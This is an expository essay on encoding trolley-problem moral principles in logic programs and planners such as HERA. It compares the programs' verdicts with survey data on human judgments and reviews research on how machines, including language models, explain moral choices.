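Each death has a utility of −1 and each survival +1. Throwing the switch therefore yields −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining yields −4. The intention behind throwing the switch is that the five do not die. Each moral principle is a logical formula, and the library checks whether the formula is true of an option.

HERA includes a principle inspired by Pareto dominance in economics. It forbids an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. In the bystander case, it permits both options, because each saves someone who would die under the other. Suppose instead that a boat will sink with everyone on board unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. That person dies either way, so keeping him on board is worse for the others and better for nobody, and the principle forbids it.

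Double effect also permits throwing him overboard. HERA uses the but-for test, and he would have drowned anyway, so the program does not count the crew's action as a cause of his death.

In the third example, which involves speech, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie motivates him, and he becomes healthier. The utilitarian principle requires the lie, but double effect forbids it because his false belief is bad and is the means to his health. If the modeller gives a negative utility to the lie instead of the belief, double effect still forbids the lie, because the action is then bad in itself.

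HERA can also represent uncertainty about utilities. In one example, a robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or whether killing three people is good, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. At first it is 50% confident that the utilitarian principle permits baking the cake. Hearing people praise a cake doesn't change this, because more utility is at stake in the deaths, and that determines which option is best. After people also condemn a death, its confidence rises to 80%.

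The equations are shorter than an event calculus program, but they don't represent time or the trolley's movement, so the modeller has to assume the link from the switch to a death instead of deriving it. Lindner and colleagues cite having to build these models by hand as a limitation.

### Why a plan needs its own verdict

A machine usually has to carry out a sequence of actions, and judging them one by one can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian who judged each step separately would forbid any step that made matters worse, such as a surgeon's first incision, even if it were necessary for a much better result later.

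Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), therefore apply moral principles to complete plans. They use a standard planning language and add utilities and automatic actions that take place at fixed times. A plan is permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in the plan has a negative utility.
2. At least one of the agent's goals is good.
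3. None of the goals is bad.
4. No bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal.
5. The total utility of the final state is positive.

To test whether a fact is a means, we delete it from the effects of some of the plan's actions and run the plan again. The fact was a means if the goal then fails for at least one selection of actions. Two examples show why we have to try different selections. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that somebody can see an object. The object stays visible if we remove the light from only one action, so we have to remove it from both. But if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing the effect of both presses leaves the final state unchanged, so we have to remove the effect of only one.

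Pulling the lever in the bystander case meets all five conditions. Pushing the man off the footbridge violates two, because the modeller gave the push a utility of −1 and because the man's death is a means. The second violation relies on a rule that the five die if the man is still on the bridge, which the modeller uses instead of modelling how his body stops the trolley.

The test removes only one fact at a time, so it still fails for Ian's two heavy men if the modeller writes each man's death as a separate fact. Only the stipulation that pushing is bad in itself would then forbid the plan.

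The fifth condition can give a different result depending on whether the modeller counts people the choice doesn't affect. Suppose five people are on the side track and one is on the main track, with a utility of 1 for each survivor and −1 for each death. Pulling the lever gives a total of −4, so it is impermissible. If the modeller also includes ten people on a nearby platform who are safe either way, the total is 6 and the plan becomes permissible. Comparing the plan's total with the total for doing nothing would avoid this.

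The paper also determines how hard it is for a computer to check a plan:

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Cause no harm; use no harm as a means; double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian principle; prevent all avoidable harm | PSPACE-complete |

The problems in the top row take one pass through the plan. In the middle row, one selection of actions or effects can be enough to show that a plan is impermissible, but to show that it is permissible, the program has to rule out every selection. A plan with 20 actions has over a million selections. The problems in the bottom row are as hard as planning, because the program has to know whether any other plan would have a better result. The utilitarian rule is among the hardest to apply to plans, although it was the easiest to apply to a single choice at a switch.

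### Pablo's two lies

Speech adds a further difficulty because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, while its results may depend on whether it is true. In HERA, the person building the model declares that the robot is lying. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) instead derives whether a statement is a lie from the speaker's beliefs.

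Their starting point is a dispute from the 1790s. Benjamin Constant argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that a murderer looking for his victim has no such right. Immanuel Kant replied that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions. He added that a liar is responsible for any harm that follows, because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether what they say is true.

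Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939) reads like a test of this argument. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists interrogate the anarchist Pablo Ibbieta about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. In the paper's stylised version, Pablo first names Madrid and later the cemetery. He believes both answers are false, but Ramon is at the cemetery, where the Falangists find and kill him.

The program contains one set of facts for Pablo's beliefs and one for the true state of the world:

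| | Pablo's beliefs | True state |
|---|---|---|
| Where Ramon is | family's house | cemetery |
| Answers the Falangists would find credible | family's house, cemetery, Madrid | family's house, cemetery |
| The Falangists | hostile, murderers | hostile, murderers |

The same causal rules apply to both. In simplified form, three of them are:

```
check(L) ← says(pablo, L), credible(L)
kill     ← check(L), at(ramon, L)
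harm     ← check(L), not at(ramon, L), not escaped
```

The Falangists search any place they find credible. If Ramon is there, they kill him. If he is not, they harm Pablo for lying, unless Pablo has escaped. Pablo gets a chance to escape only if they leave for Madrid. The rules give the consequences Pablo expects when applied to his beliefs, and the actual consequences when applied to the true state.

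A statement is honest if Pablo believes it and true if it matches the true state. The statement about Madrid is therefore an *objective lie*, dishonest and false, and the one about the cemetery is an *erroneous lie*, dishonest but true.

The authors assign a utility of −4 to a killing and −3 to a harm. They don't print the totals for each decision, but these follow from the rules if the Falangists also harm Pablo once for staying silent or for giving an answer they don't believe:

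| Pablo's decision | Expected total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Name the family's house | −4 | −3 |
| Name Madrid and escape if possible | 0 | −3 |
| Name the cemetery | −3 | −4 |
| Stay silent | −3 | −3 |

The honest answer would not have led them to Ramon, because Pablo was wrong about where he was.

Icard and colleagues compare three kinds of moral theory, two of them in two versions. They call Constant's position principialism, which treats honesty as a principle with exceptions.

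| Theory | Madrid | Cemetery | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | forbidden | forbidden | Pablo is dishonest |
| Principialism 1 | permitted | permitted | murderers do not deserve the truth |
| Principialism 2 | permitted | permitted | Pablo expects the truth to do more harm |
| Expected consequences | permitted, with the escape | forbidden | only Madrid seems harmless to Pablo |
| Actual consequences | permitted | forbidden | the cemetery leads to Ramon's death |

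These verdicts apply to complete decisions. If each statement is judged separately, without silence or escape as options, expected consequences permit both lies. Deontology then forbids everything Pablo could say, because lying breaks the maxim against lying, and he would expect telling the truth to break the maxim against enabling a killing. Silence breaks neither maxim, so the dilemma disappears if he can stay silent.

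Kant's point about answerability does not affect the deontological verdict. The program classifies the second lie as erroneous, but the maxim against lying depends only on dishonesty, so it applies equally to both lies.

Some verdicts depend on the exact utilities. Principialism 2 permits the cemetery lie because the lie's utility of −3 is better than the truth's −4. If a harm also counted as −4, the lie would be no better than the truth and would become impermissible. On the authors' scale, two harms of any kind are worse than a killing. The authors set these numbers by hand, and their only argument for them is that life and death are at stake.

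### New facts, same rules

Icard and colleagues change the scene in two ways without changing any rule. In one variant, they add the fact that the Falangists would find Madrid credible, so the Falangists go there and Pablo can escape. This fact belongs to the true state, so it improves the actual result from −3 to 0 on the totals above, but it does not affect expected consequences, which depend only on Pablo's beliefs. According to the paper, the theories now diverge, because expected consequences favour Madrid while principialism permits both lies. But the program's expected consequences already favoured Madrid in the original scene.

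In the other variant, Pablo talks to a good friend who has a private motive to kill Ramon, and again names the cemetery. The encoding omits the fact `murderer` but keeps the rule that leads to the killing. Principialism 1 now forbids the lie because the friend is not a murderer, while principialism 2 still permits it because the truth would do more harm. Deontology forbids it as before.

This separates Constant's appeal to a right to the truth from an appeal to consequences. However, the paper describes the exception in principialism 1 as covering "murderous intent", which the friend seems to have. He falls outside the exception only because the program uses `murderer` to describe a person's nature, so the verdict depends on the modeller's choice of label.

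Both variants also keep the interrogation and its causal rules. A trolley case would need new causal rules, but the moral rules could stay.

The program evaluates only one decision-maker, Pablo, and treats everyone else's actions as reactions of the environment. It therefore treats the Falangists' decision to kill Ramon like the movement of a trolley rolling downhill. Under the 2018 distinction, Pablo's statement would enable the killing and the Falangists would cause it. The program also treats anything Pablo doesn't believe as something he believes to be false, so it cannot represent a speaker who has no belief either way about whether his statement is true.

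### Duties that arise along the way

The authors would like to cover promises next. A promise creates a new duty, whereas Pablo's duties are fixed from the start. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) offers one way to represent this, although it is intended for legal contracts. In their example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to lock it again, and locking it creates an obligation to notify a manager.

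They define something as obligatory if it is true in every situation that is acceptable from the agent's present one. An action can create or end an obligation, which otherwise persists, much as a fluent does under the rule of inertia. This lets the logic represent a promise. But the standard version requires at least one acceptable situation, so it can't represent a strict moral dilemma, in which an act and its opposite are both obligatory.

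Logically compatible obligations can still conflict when time is short. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested five planning agents on 1,000 simulated rescues. A user assigns each agent one of five victims to rescue, and the agent may come across others on the way. The agents share the same description of actions and differ only in their rules for departing from the assigned task.

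One agent makes a detour whenever this seems to improve the outcome and the victim is not in a hazard zone. Another, the "dutiful" agent, also checks that it can still save the assigned victim, and makes at most one detour. When crossing hazards took no extra time, the dutiful agent saved the assigned victim in 81% of the scenarios, compared with 51% for the agent without the check. It also saved more people overall, averaging 1.54 against 1.36. The other agent saved fewer people, even though it was less restricted, because it judges each detour without considering the effect on the rest of the plan.

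Facts and ethics are less separate here than in ACE, because the agents' moral rules refer directly to victims, hazard zones and rescue tasks. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that a new domain would need new rules.

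## Do the verdicts agree with what people judge?

The programmers took their moral rules from philosophers but also compare the results with ordinary people's judgments. Deckert and colleagues note under their table of verdicts that, in surveys, 85% of people call the action permissible in the bystander case, 56% in the loop case and 12% in the footbridge case.

### Where the figures come from

They credit the figures to *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007). The researchers ran a website called the Moral Sense Test, where about 5,000 visitors judged at least one of four train cases between September 2003 and January 2004. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control case, and answered yes or no to whether the action was morally permissible. The main analysis uses only the first case each person saw, so earlier cases could not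 influence the answer. Visitors came from 120 countries, but Americans gave 2,218 of the 2,646 answers about Denise and Frank.

| Agent | Choice | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Denise | turn a train away from five people, onto a track with one person | 89% |
| Frank | shove a large man off a footbridge to stop the train | 11% |
| Ned | turn the train onto a side track, where a heavy man slows it down and the five escape | 56% |
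| Oscar | as for Ned, but a heavy object slows the train and a man is standing in front of it | 72% |

The paper's results section gives 89% and 11% for the first two cases, not the 85% and 12% that Feltz and May (2017) also quote in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*. The difference is too small to affect any argument here.

The stories differ from the philosophers' versions in ways that could matter more. Denise is a passenger on the train, not a bystander. Readers of Ned's story aren't told that the side track loops back, only that the switch will "temporarily" turn the train onto it, so they have to work out why the five are still in danger.

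The cases of Ned and Oscar are the most informative pair. Both men throw a switch, and in both cases one man dies and five live. The only difference is whether the man's body or the object behind him slows the train. The gap of 16 percentage points between people's judgments of the two cases therefore suggests that people care whether a harm is a means to saving the five.

### Larger samples and unstable answers

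Two later studies had many more participants. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, repeated all four cases, with 6,842 participants for the first pair and 7,923 for the second. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, which also had a section on the classic trolley cases.

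| Survey | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Object behind the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | 89% | 56% | 11% | 72% |
| Klein and colleagues | 71% | 53% | 17% | 64% |
| Awad and colleagues (average of countries) | 81% | 72% | 51% | not asked |

The order is the same in every row, and Awad and colleagues found it in each of their 42 countries. The percentages vary much more. In their data, about half of participants would push the man, compared with about one in nine in 2007. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference, since they asked what the man on the bridge *should* do rather than what is permissible. Their participants were also volunteers, and of those who filled in a questionnaire, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32.

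Willingness to sacrifice the one person also varied between countries. It was higher in societies where it is easy to form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.67 for the switch case. A program that describes only tracks, people and trolleys cannot represent this variation.

Judgments about the loop case vary especially widely. Feltz and May list four studies in which 48%, 56%, 77% and 89% of participants accepted the action. In the last two, putting a heavy object behind the man made no difference, although Feltz and May think such studies were probably too small to detect a small effect.

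People's judgments also depend on what they have just read. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that more people accept the action in the loop case after reading the switch case than after reading a case where the agent pushes someone. According to Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, judgments shift only for actions that people normally accept, and only when those actions come straight after one that people reject.

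Training in philosophy doesn't seem to make people's judgements less sensitive to the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) cite their earlier finding that order shifts professional philosophers' answers as much as other people's. Their draft, *Ethicists' Judgments*, adds that a forced delay for reflection did not reduce the effect. Ned's program gives the same verdict on a case whichever case we run first, so it would need some memory of earlier cases to model these judgements fully.

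### What a verdict can say about a 56% split

One way to score the programs is to count a verdict as correct if most people agree with it. By this standard, triple effect scores best on the 2007 figures, because it permits the switch and the loop but not the push. The utilitarian rule scores best on the 2020 figures, because a narrow majority would also push the man. Double effect fails on the loop case in all three surveys.

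Yet Hauser and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for double effect, because they compare cases with each other instead of counting majorities. Double effect permits Oscar's action and forbids Ned's, which explains why people find Oscar's more acceptable. Triple effect, as Dietz Saldanha and colleagues encode it, permits both, so it doesn't explain the difference. Which doctrine the survey supports therefore depends on how we score it.

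The program derives a yes-or-no verdict from one principle, while the 56% summarizes many people's answers. People could be split because some apply triple effect and others double effect, because everybody finds the case borderline and answers almost at random, or because they read the story differently. Either verdict from the program is compatible with all three explanations.

Agreement on the three standard cases is also weak evidence because few patterns of majority judgment are possible. If people accept the switch most readily and the push least, the majority can accept all three actions, all but the push, only the switch, or none. The utilitarian rule permits all three, triple effect permits all but the push, and double effect permits only the switch. One of these doctrines was therefore bound to fit unless most people rejected even the switch. The programmers also knew the expected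 verdicts before they wrote their clauses, and on the footbridge they could get the expected one by choosing where to write `d`.

### Predicting a fourth case

A better test is to fix the rules first and then predict judgements that were not used to write them. Oscar's case allows a small trial because it does not appear in the printed version of either Dietz Saldanha and colleagues' program or Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program. The trial below is an exercise and does not come from either paper.

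For the fluent calculus, we can use the version that keeps the real and imagined scenes apart and add a fluent `o2` for the heavy object on the side track. The imagined scene without the man starts from

```
causes(empty, change, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ o2, 1)
```

The trolley reaches segment 2 and stays there, because the clause that takes it round the loop requires `c2`, a clear track. Nobody dies in this scene, so the rule for double effect permits Oscar to throw the switch. The same rule forbids Ned to throw it, which matches the direction of the surveys, where more people judge Oscar's action permissible than Ned's.

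The 2015 program, by contrast, forbids Oscar's action as well as Ned's. As with the boulder on the main track, its test for prevention does not check whether anything else would have stopped the trolley, so the program ignores the heavy object and treats the man's death as a means. The two programs encode the same doctrine and give the same verdicts on all three standard cases, but they differ on the first new one.

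We can also try to predict percentages by supposing that each person consistently applies one principle. In the 2007 data, the 11% who accept the push would be utilitarians. Another 45% would follow triple effect, which brings acceptance of the loop to 56%, and 33% would follow double effect, which brings acceptance of the switch to 89%. The remaining 11% would reject every sacrifice. This fits the three figures exactly, but only because we chose three shares to match them.

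All three principles permit Oscar's action, so the model predicts that 89% of people will accept it, but only 72% did. With the figures from Klein and colleagues, it predicts 71%, and 64% accepted the action. Some of the error may come from differences between the stories, but the model also mispredicts how individuals judge the two cases. It implies that the 33% who follow double effect will accept Oscar's action and reject Ned's, but only 5.8% of the people who saw both cases in one session judged them differently.

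Hauser and colleagues suspect that people repeated their first answer because the two texts are almost identical. So they wrote to people who had seen only one of the cases, and 207 judged the other after an average of 20 weeks. This time, 33% accepted Oscar's action and rejected Ned's. But the researchers had contacted only people who had already accepted Oscar's action or rejected Ned's, so the figure is a poor guide to the population as a whole.

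A full test would need many more cases. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used 32 scenarios, two of them controls, and had participants rate each harmful act or omission on a scale. A set like this could be used as follows:

1. The modellers publish their moral rules and their instructions for turning a story into clauses.
2. Two people who have not seen the survey results encode each story independently.
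3. The program predicts which of two similar cases people will find more acceptable.
4. The researchers compare its success with that of a much simpler rule, such as "save the most people, but don't push anyone".

The second step matters because verdicts can depend on how a modeller divides up events. The last step matters because the simple rule already gives the majority verdict from 2007 in all four train cases, and it may also be hard to improve on in other cases. Feltz and May combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. They found that people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, but mostly when the agent touches the victim, and the trolley programs have no fluent for touching somebody. In studies that compared separate groups on a rating scale, the average difference was 0.99 standard deviations with personal contact and 0.41 without.

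### A moral grammar or an alarm?

The programs may still resemble the way people think. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and co-author of the 2007 survey, proposed that people have a *moral grammar*, an idea drawn from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, because they apply the rule unconsciously. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) similarly argues that a moral faculty produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions.

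On Mikhail's account, a person who hears a trolley story first works out what happens when and what causes what. The person then identifies the good and bad effects and infers which of them the agent intends as ends or means and which are side effects. Moral rules, including a version of double effect, apply only after these steps. The programs do much the same, except that a modeller has already turned the story into events and effects.

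Mikhail's version of double effect also suggests an answer to the problem of closeness. As Feltz and May quote it, the prohibited act may be battery as well as homicide, so being hit by a trolley is itself a harm.

People's explanations of their judgements support the idea that the rules are unconscious. Hauser and colleagues examined the explanations of people who accepted Denise's action and rejected Frank's, excluding answers that were blank or changed the story, which left 330. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases and based the judgement on it. Even by this generous standard, 70% were insufficient, as were 59% of those from participants who had read moral philosophy. This counts against a program's explicit derivation as a model of how people justify their judgements, but not as a model of what happens unconsciously.

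The main rival is the psychologist Joshua Greene's *dual-process* account. It holds that slow, deliberate reasoning tends to favour saving the most lives, while a fast emotional response resists certain kinds of harm. The thought of pushing a man triggers this response, but the thought of throwing a switch hardly does. Feltz and May describe Greene's later view that an "alarm gizmo" in the mind reacts to typical acts of violence, in which someone actively and personally harms a victim as a means.

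Neither account explains all of people's judgments. Ned and Oscar perform the same impersonal action, so a simple division between personal and impersonal harm cannot explain why people judge them differently. Mikhail's account has trouble explaining why harming someone as a means has only a weak effect on judgments when there is no physical contact, because double effect does not take contact into account. Feltz and May suggest that contact might just help people notice that a harm is a means, but they leave the question open.

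Logic programs can model both accounts. In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira treat their constraints on forbidden actions as the emotional response and the later comparison of consequences as deliberation. Their program reaches its verdicts in two stages, but we cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether people do the same. That would require evidence about how people reach their judgments, such as how long they take or which mistakes they make under pressure.

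### Modelling judgement and saying what is right

Deckert and colleagues care about survey data because they want to model human reasoning. They write on one slide, "We do not aim at suggesting a moral theory!" Saptawijaya and Pereira likewise say they are not defending the moral views they encode or resolving the dilemmas. They aim only for results that conform to those in the literature.

A theory of human judgement has to explain the 44% who reject Ned's action as well as the 56% who accept it, and why the order in which people read the cases affects their answers. These findings don't test a theory of what is right, because a narrow majority for or against an action doesn't establish whether it is right, and nobody thinks that reading about a footbridge first makes it wrong to throw a switch.

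The two aims are still connected, because many philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence for moral principles. Cushman and Greene (2011) suggest that this practice may be an extension of the ordinary habit of inventing principles to rationalise emotional reactions. Kamm designed the doctrine of triple effect to fit her intuition about the loop case, so the doctrine gains no independent support when a program applies it and agrees with people who share that intuition. Liao and colleagues go further and argue that intuitions about the loop case lose their supposed value as evidence if they depend on which case people considered before it.

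## What does the method give a machine that has to justify its choice?

Most of the people whose explanations Hauser and colleagues examined could not give a sufficient reason for their judgements. A logic program can always give one, because it reaches its verdict by applying rules to facts, and we can record which ones it used. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, consider this the main attraction of the approach. They argue that a machine must be able to explain its decisions, because checking its behaviour is not enough to justify trust in it.

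### A justification in four parts

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues print the derivation for Hank's choice but don't turn it into an explanation. The following illustration does so for the repaired version of the program.

| Part | Explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened | If Hank had done nothing, the trolley would have killed both people on the main track. | final state for `donothing`, with casualties `d ∘ d` |
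| What the choice caused | Changing the switch sent the trolley onto the side track, where it killed one man. | final state for `change`, with casualties `d` |
| Which rule applied | Double effect permits the change because fewer people die and the two would also have survived with the side track empty. | the clauses for `prefer` and `permissible` |
| What would reverse the verdict | With only one person on the main track, Hank would not have been permitted to change the switch. | a second run with one `h1` removed |

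The least model contains everything needed for the first three rows. For the last row, we have to change a fact and run the program again. With one `h1` fewer, each choice leads to one death, so changing the switch is no longer preferable. Other changes would also reverse the verdict, such as a second man on the side track or an extra clause that makes the side track loop back to the main one. The program has no rule for choosing which of these changes to include in a justification.

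The derivation guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict, which is useful even when the program is wrong. For example, when the unrepaired preference clause permits Hank to kill two people to save one, the explanation would include the false claim that nobody dies if he changes the switch, and a reader would notice the mistake at once.

The guarantee covers only the formal steps, not the truth of the premises or the translation of the result into English. The derivation would be the same if there were really only one person on the main track, if injuries mattered as well as deaths, or if double effect were the wrong principle. Somebody also has to write the templates that turn `d ∘ d` into "killed both people", and a language model that rewrites the result in friendlier prose could add a reason that the program never used.

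### Taking reasons out of a moral principle

In their 2018 paper on plans, Lindner and colleagues expected that a planning system could explain why one plan is morally better than another by naming the principles the worse plan violates. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* describes an explanation component for single choices that Lindner and Möllney built as part of the HERA library. It uses the same logical formula for the verdict and the reasons.

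Their example has one person on each track. The do-no-harm principle forbids any action that causes a bad consequence, so in this scene it amounts to:

```
impermissible(pull) ↔
    (bad(death1)    and causes(pull, death1))    or
    (bad(death2)    and causes(pull, death2))    or
    (bad(survival1) and causes(pull, survival1)) or
    (bad(survival2) and causes(pull, survival2))
```

Pulling the lever kills person 2, so only the second line in brackets is true. Its two conditions together are a *sufficient reason*, a minimal set of true conditions that is enough for the verdict. Each is also a *necessary reason*, since the verdict would have been different without it. HERA can therefore explain that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death of person 2. Lindner and Möllney prefer explanations based on a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, because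 they are short and to the point.

These explanations are not always available. If pulling the lever killed two people, either death would be enough to forbid it. Neither death would be necessary for the verdict, because preventing just one would not make pulling the lever permissible. The verdict is overdetermined, like the pollution of the lake in the example of the two factories. HERA can still list the two sufficient reasons separately, or state the necessary reason that pulling the lever causes at least one of the deaths.

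The method was also slow for double effect, the principle that matters most in the trolley cases. HERA explained verdicts under the do-no-harm principle very quickly, but those under double effect took several minutes on a desktop computer, even with one person on each track. The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, and the program listed all of them. Lindner and Möllney planned to use faster algorithms. A machine could also act first and work out its explanation later, because people usually ask for one afterwards.

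A correct reason may still be the wrong thing to tell someone. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which you visit a friend in hospital. It would be odd to tell your friend that you came because visiting is not bad, or because it causes no harm. A good answer would mention that you care about them, but none of HERA's principles contains anything like that.

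### Why this rather than that?

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, let the user decide which alternative the explanation should cover. Suppose a planning system recommends leaving the lever alone, and a railway worker asks why it didn't recommend pulling it. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a plan that includes pulling the lever and also satisfies the chosen moral principle.
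2. If there is no such plan, it drops the principle and finds a plan that merely includes pulling the lever.
3. It extracts the reasons for its verdict on each of the two plans.
4. It presents the two verdicts side by side with their reasons.

Under the do-no-harm principle, the worker learns that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, while pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the one death. The worker can then ask the same question under the utilitarian principle and compare the answers.

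An explanation of this kind can't be more detailed than the action description. In the trolley model that Krarup and colleagues use, the one person's death is a built-in effect of pulling the lever, so saying that pulling it causes the death only repeats what the modeller entered. Hank's program derives the trolley's path, so it could also explain how the death comes about.

Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot. They recruited 300 people online and analysed 245 responses after excluding people who finished implausibly quickly or took more than half an hour. Each participant read the robot's verdict on the bystander case, with an explanation based on one of three principles, and then rated how likely the robot was to reach various verdicts on the footbridge case. Participants thought the robot more likely to approve of the push if they had read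 that saving five lives is better than saving one, and less likely if they had read that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. The robot had permitted pulling the lever in both conditions, so the difference must come from the explanations. Adding the verdict on the alternative made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that people can apply a stated reason to a new case. However, every group received an explanation, so we don't know how well people would have predicted from the verdict alone. Participants also had to assume for themselves that pushing a man is inherently bad. The sentence about levers doesn't imply this, and in the formal model pushing is inherently bad only if the modeller gives it a negative value. A reader who didn't share the modeller's view of pushing would have made the wrong prediction from an accurate explanation.

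### How language models explain their choices

A language model can give a fluent explanation for almost any verdict, but nothing in how it generates that text ensures that the stated reasons produced the verdict. Several studies from 2026 measure how closely a model's stated reasons are connected to its verdicts.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 language models to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem. Another language model sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. It placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. For most models, the stage of the reasoning roughly matched the stage of the chosen action, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few,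 including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave higher-stage arguments for choices that the researchers consider typical of lower stages.

I am not sure how much the mismatch shows. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage can argue for or against the same action, so it is unclear how to assign a stage to an action. The study also tests only whether an explanation fits the choice, so a model could score perfectly with explanations made up after the choice.

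Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, made a more direct comparison by having five models judge 100 scenarios, once immediately and once after extra reasoning. The models also named the moral theory behind each answer. The extra reasoning changed 1% to 9% of the verdicts, depending on the model, but 9% to 19% of the named theories. So a model often kept its verdict but changed the theory meant to support it.

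Part of that difference is noise. When Madur repeated a question three times without changing the mode, the named theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, while the verdict varied in at most 7. The models could also choose from six theory labels but only two verdicts, which leaves more room for the label to change. Average extra reasoning ranged from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the models are hard to compare.

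Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer to agreement on the 21 scenarios where they initially disagreed. The average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, though the improvement was not statistically significant in a second test.

In a logic program, the principle is an input, so we can switch it from double effect to triple effect. If both principles permit Hank's action, the two derivations show which conditions were used under each.

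Better arguments don't necessarily mean better judgement either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model by having it write competing arguments about moral dilemmas and rewarding the ones it judged best. The trained model was more decisive. Reversing the order of the two options in an ambiguous dilemma changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

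### Following a ranking of moral rules

Developers now guide deployed assistants with written principles, such as those Anthropic published as *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). It therefore matters whether a model can follow a written order of priority.

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 dilemmas and four rankings of moral rules. Under one ranking, the model must minimise harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. Another first bans directly harming a human, then requires the model to minimise the number of humans harmed. A model that follows this ranking should refuse to push the man off the footbridge. The dilemmas list the consequences of every option, so the models only have to apply the ranking.

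Ten fairly small open-weight models answered with and without a ranking. Nine of them put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm when they had no ranking. When given one, the ten models had average scores between 0.84 and 0.92 out of 1. They did better on rankings that include bans on direct harm than on those that only ask them to minimise harm. The scores for different rankings are not strictly comparable, because each ranking contains different rules and because a model that already avoids direct harm scores high on a ban without having to follow any instruction. Several models also did not follow the order of humans, animals and robots.

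A solver would apply any of these rankings exactly, since a lower rule could override a higher one only if somebody had written the program that way. Stronger language models may well come close to this, but we could check whether they follow a ranking only by testing them on examples, whereas we can read a program to see how its ranking works.

### Who supplies the premises?

Even a perfect record of the reasoning does little to justify a choice if the program starts from the wrong facts. Most objections to the method concern how the program gets its facts.

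**Somebody has to write the action description.** Nobody can write a program for every situation a household robot might encounter. Berreby and colleagues hoped to reduce the work with a general language that could be adapted to many domains. In practice, a robot that plans its actions already has a list of their preconditions and effects, and Lindner and colleagues' approach mainly adds moral values to it. But engineers write that list to get a task done. A delivery robot can plan its route without the fact that opening a door will wake a sleeping baby, so that fact will be missing when the robot has to justify opening the door.

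**Perception is uncertain.** Hank's program needs the number of people on each track, but a camera supplies only probabilities. One remedy is to run the program on each scene consistent with the camera's output. Suppose the shape on the side track is either a man or a signal post. Changing the switch is permissible in both scenes, so Hank doesn't need to find out which it is. If instead there might be only one person on the main track, the two runs give different verdicts, and he should look again if he has time. A machine can therefore also use the last part of the four-part justification, the fact that would reverse the verdict, to decide which observation to check.

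This works for a handful of doubtful facts, but ten already produce 1,024 possible scenes. If the verdicts differ and there is no time to look again, the machine needs a rule for acting under risk, which none of the trolley principles contains. If the program stores beliefs separately from the true state of the world, as the program for Pablo's lies does, we can see after a mistake whether the error was in the observation or in the rule.

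**People set the values by hand.** HERA's version of deontology permits any action that isn't bad in itself. Lindner and Möllney gave pulling the lever a neutral value, so the principle permits it. They acknowledge that many textbooks claim the opposite, and that a negative value would have produced the textbook verdict. The program's explanation would then be that pulling the lever is impermissible because it is bad. That would accurately describe what the program did, but it would give someone who doubts that pulling the lever is bad no reason to change their mind.

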